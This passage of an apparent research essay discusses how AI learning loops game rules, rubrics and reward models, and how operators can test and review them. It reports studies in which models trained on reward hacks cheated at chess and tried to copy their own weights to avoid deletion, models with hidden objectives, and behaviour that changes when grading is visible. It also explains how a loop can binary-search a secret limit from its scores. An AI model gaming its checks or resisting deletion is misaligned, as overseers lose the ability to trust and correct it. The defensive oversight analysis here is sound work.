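Unlike the bird experiment, this result suggests that a learned rule can stay within limits. The result is less reassuring for a learning loop than for someone chatting with the model, because a loop grades its agent in every round and grading triggers the bad behaviour.

Other results suggest that training on reward hacks can affect behavior more widely. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, models trained on trivial examples of gaming later cheated at chess, and some tried to copy their own weights to avoid deletion. The instructions used during training may partly explain why the results differ. Anthropic reports that a model trained on examples of test hacking does not learn to hack if the training prompts ask for the hacks. Training on the same examples can therefore put different rules into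 the weights, depending on the accompanying prompts.

### A new model, the same text

A written rule takes effect only through the model that interprets it, so replacing the model can change the rule's effect without any edit to its text. For example, "Escalate refunds above 100 dollars" doesn't specify whether two refunds of 60 dollars to the same customer count together, or whether shipping is included. One model might escalate a refund of 95 dollars plus 10 for shipping and its successor might not, even though the rule's file, hash and history are unchanged.

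Such gaps are common even in documents that companies write carefully. Anthropic asked models from four companies more than 300,000 questions about conflicts between values. Each model prioritized the values differently, and the researchers found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in the specifications meant to guide them.

Machine-optimised text should be even more sensitive to a change of model, and the evidence partly supports this. Melamed and colleagues used Vicuna to find 100 garbled prompts, gave them to other models and had GPT-4 grade the responses. The prompts earned the top grade 75 times with Gemini Pro, 62 times with GPT-4 and 36 times with Claude 3 Haiku. A loop that stored such prompts as rules and switched from Gemini Pro to Claude 3 Haiku would have lost about half of its working rules.

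Batorski and colleagues conclude that their prompts also transfer poorly between models, but the loss is smaller than their figures suggest. OLMo-3-7B scored 89.7% on school mathematics with a prompt that Llama-3.2-1B scored only 36.5% with. Llama scored 38.7% with its own best unrelated prompt, so most of the gap is due to Llama being a weaker model. Qwen3.5-0.8B did lose accuracy, scoring 37.8% with the borrowed prompt and 53.2% with its own.

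An edit to a readable prompt can also switch on behaviour stored in weights, even if it only changes a name and gives a reviewer no reason to object. Nief and colleagues trained one student model under a system prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the model mentioned wolves, its teacher's favourite animal, in 97.9% of answers about its preferences. With a prompt that introduced it as Qwen, the figure was 0.9%.

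Operators can treat the model that interprets a text rule as part of that rule. They would record the model's exact version next to the rule, protect the setting that selects the model, and repeat the acceptance tests when the model changes. Rules written as code depend less on the model, because a condition such as `refund > 100` means the same under any model. But if a model reads the refund amount from the customer's message, a new model may pass a different number to the same code.

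### Hidden from the loop or from the reviewer

Keeping a rule from the loop and keeping it from reviewers have opposite effects on safety.

| | Reviewers can read the rule | Reviewers can't read it |
|---|---|---|
| The loop can inspect it | A published rubric: open to gaming, but people can find the gaps | A learned reward model that the loop trains against: open to gaming, and hard to repair |
| The loop can't inspect it | A private checker: harder to game, and people can still correct it | A secret learned scorer: harder to game, but its faults may go unnoticed |

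In the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, hacks were more frequent when the checking functions were visible, which suggests that hiding a checker from the loop can reduce gaming. Hiding it from reviewers as well adds little protection and removes their chance to catch a mistake. Operators can hide the checker from the loop but not from reviewers by keeping it in ordinary code that the loop cannot access.

Keeping a rule secret also works only for a while, because the loop can infer the rule from its scores. Suppose the loop doesn't know the refund limit, but its score falls whenever it fails to escalate a refund above that limit. If the limit lies between 0 and 1,024 dollars, the loop can try the midpoint, see which half contains the limit, and repeat. Ten tries are enough to find the limit to the nearest dollar. Kim and Choi's students learned a far subtler preference from scores alone.

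An optimiser can exploit a rule that people can't read. If a training program can compute how a learned scorer's output changes with each of the agent's parameters, it can exploit the scorer without needing a description of it. Replacing a written rubric with a neural network could therefore make gaming harder for people to notice without making it harder for the loop to do.

Secrecy makes sense only for rules used for judging. The support agent has to know the refund limit to follow it, so hiding that working rule would just cause mistakes.

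### Comparing behaviour instead of text

An acceptance test works for all five forms because it compares how the old and new versions behave, without anyone having to read them. For the refund rule, a few chosen cases, such as refunds of 99, 100 and 101 dollars, would test the limit with less work than a large random sample of tickets.

Test cases have to reproduce the conditions under which the behavior appears. Qi and colleagues' model would have passed any number of tests that had no visible grader, and Nief and colleagues' student model would have seemed normal if tested with the wrong system prompt. Operators should at least run each case with and without signs of grading, using the deployed agent's system prompt.

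Two different rules can also agree on every test case. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. Only a level with the coin somewhere else could reveal the difference. Their own method gives a model contrasting beliefs about what the grader rewards, to test whether its behaviour follows those beliefs.

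Small changes take many training runs to detect. In Kim and Choi's experiments, students drifted for reasons unrelated to the judge's animal, and this shared drift varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the effect they sought. They needed 8 to 28 pairs of training runs for each setting, which few operators would run before accepting a routine update.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers examine a model's activations and weights to work out what it has learned. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked other teams, who did not know what it was, to investigate. They first taught the model about faults in reward models, which are neural networks that score answers, and then trained it to exploit those faults. This resembles a learning loop in which the agent has learned its evaluator's weaknesses.

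Anthropic has since released a benchmark of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, along with "introspection adapters", which train a model to report what it learned in fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* mentions a related method that trains an interpreter on pairs of weight changes and descriptions so that it can describe new changes. This would in effect give reviewers a written summary of an edit to weights.

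All of these tools examine the trained agent. In a loop, it would often be more useful to examine the reward model, because it is the rule used to judge the agent. The methods may well work there too, but success on agents with implanted behaviours doesn't establish that they would find an accidental bias in a reward model. A generated summary also needs testing, since a confident but wrong description of a weight change could mislead a reviewer more than no description would.

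### What readable rules cost

The most direct remedy is to require readable rules and accept some loss of performance. The measured losses vary widely with the method.

| Requirement | Measured effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a learned vector with its nearest words | The whole gain is lost | *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* |
| Penalise unnatural wording in the search for an equivalent prompt | The unpenalised prompt is closer to the original in 70% of comparisons | Melamed and colleagues |
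| Use coherent text instead of gibberish on hard science questions | From 2.2 points lost to 3.0 gained, depending on the model | Batorski and colleagues |

*RLPrompt* (2022) found that when the task was to rewrite text in a different style, fluent prompts scored much lower than the gibberish that an unrestricted search produced. Melamed and colleagues found that restricting the search to common English tokens did not reduce performance, but common words in a strange order are not much easier to review.

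Translating an opaque rule after training seems to take more work than writing it in a readable form from the start. The metric that Zhang and colleagues built for Double Ratchet suggests that the difference can be large.

A readability requirement should test whether people who read a rule can predict its effect on new cases, not just whether the rule is fluent. Batorski and colleagues' prompts were fluent, and Khashabi and colleagues' vectors matched a sensible text almost word for word, yet neither the prompts nor that text described what the rule did. A loop rewarded for fluent rules could learn to produce more like these. If reviewers read the refund rule and correctly predict the outcome of 19 out of 20 unseen tickets, the rule is readable in the sense that matters for approving changes.

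A line of code can fully express the refund limit, but a short rule for recognising angry customers would miss many cases, and a learned classifier might do much better. The support desk could keep the classifier in weights and put the decision that depends on it in code. Reviewers could then read what happens to an angry customer, even if they can't read how the system identified one.
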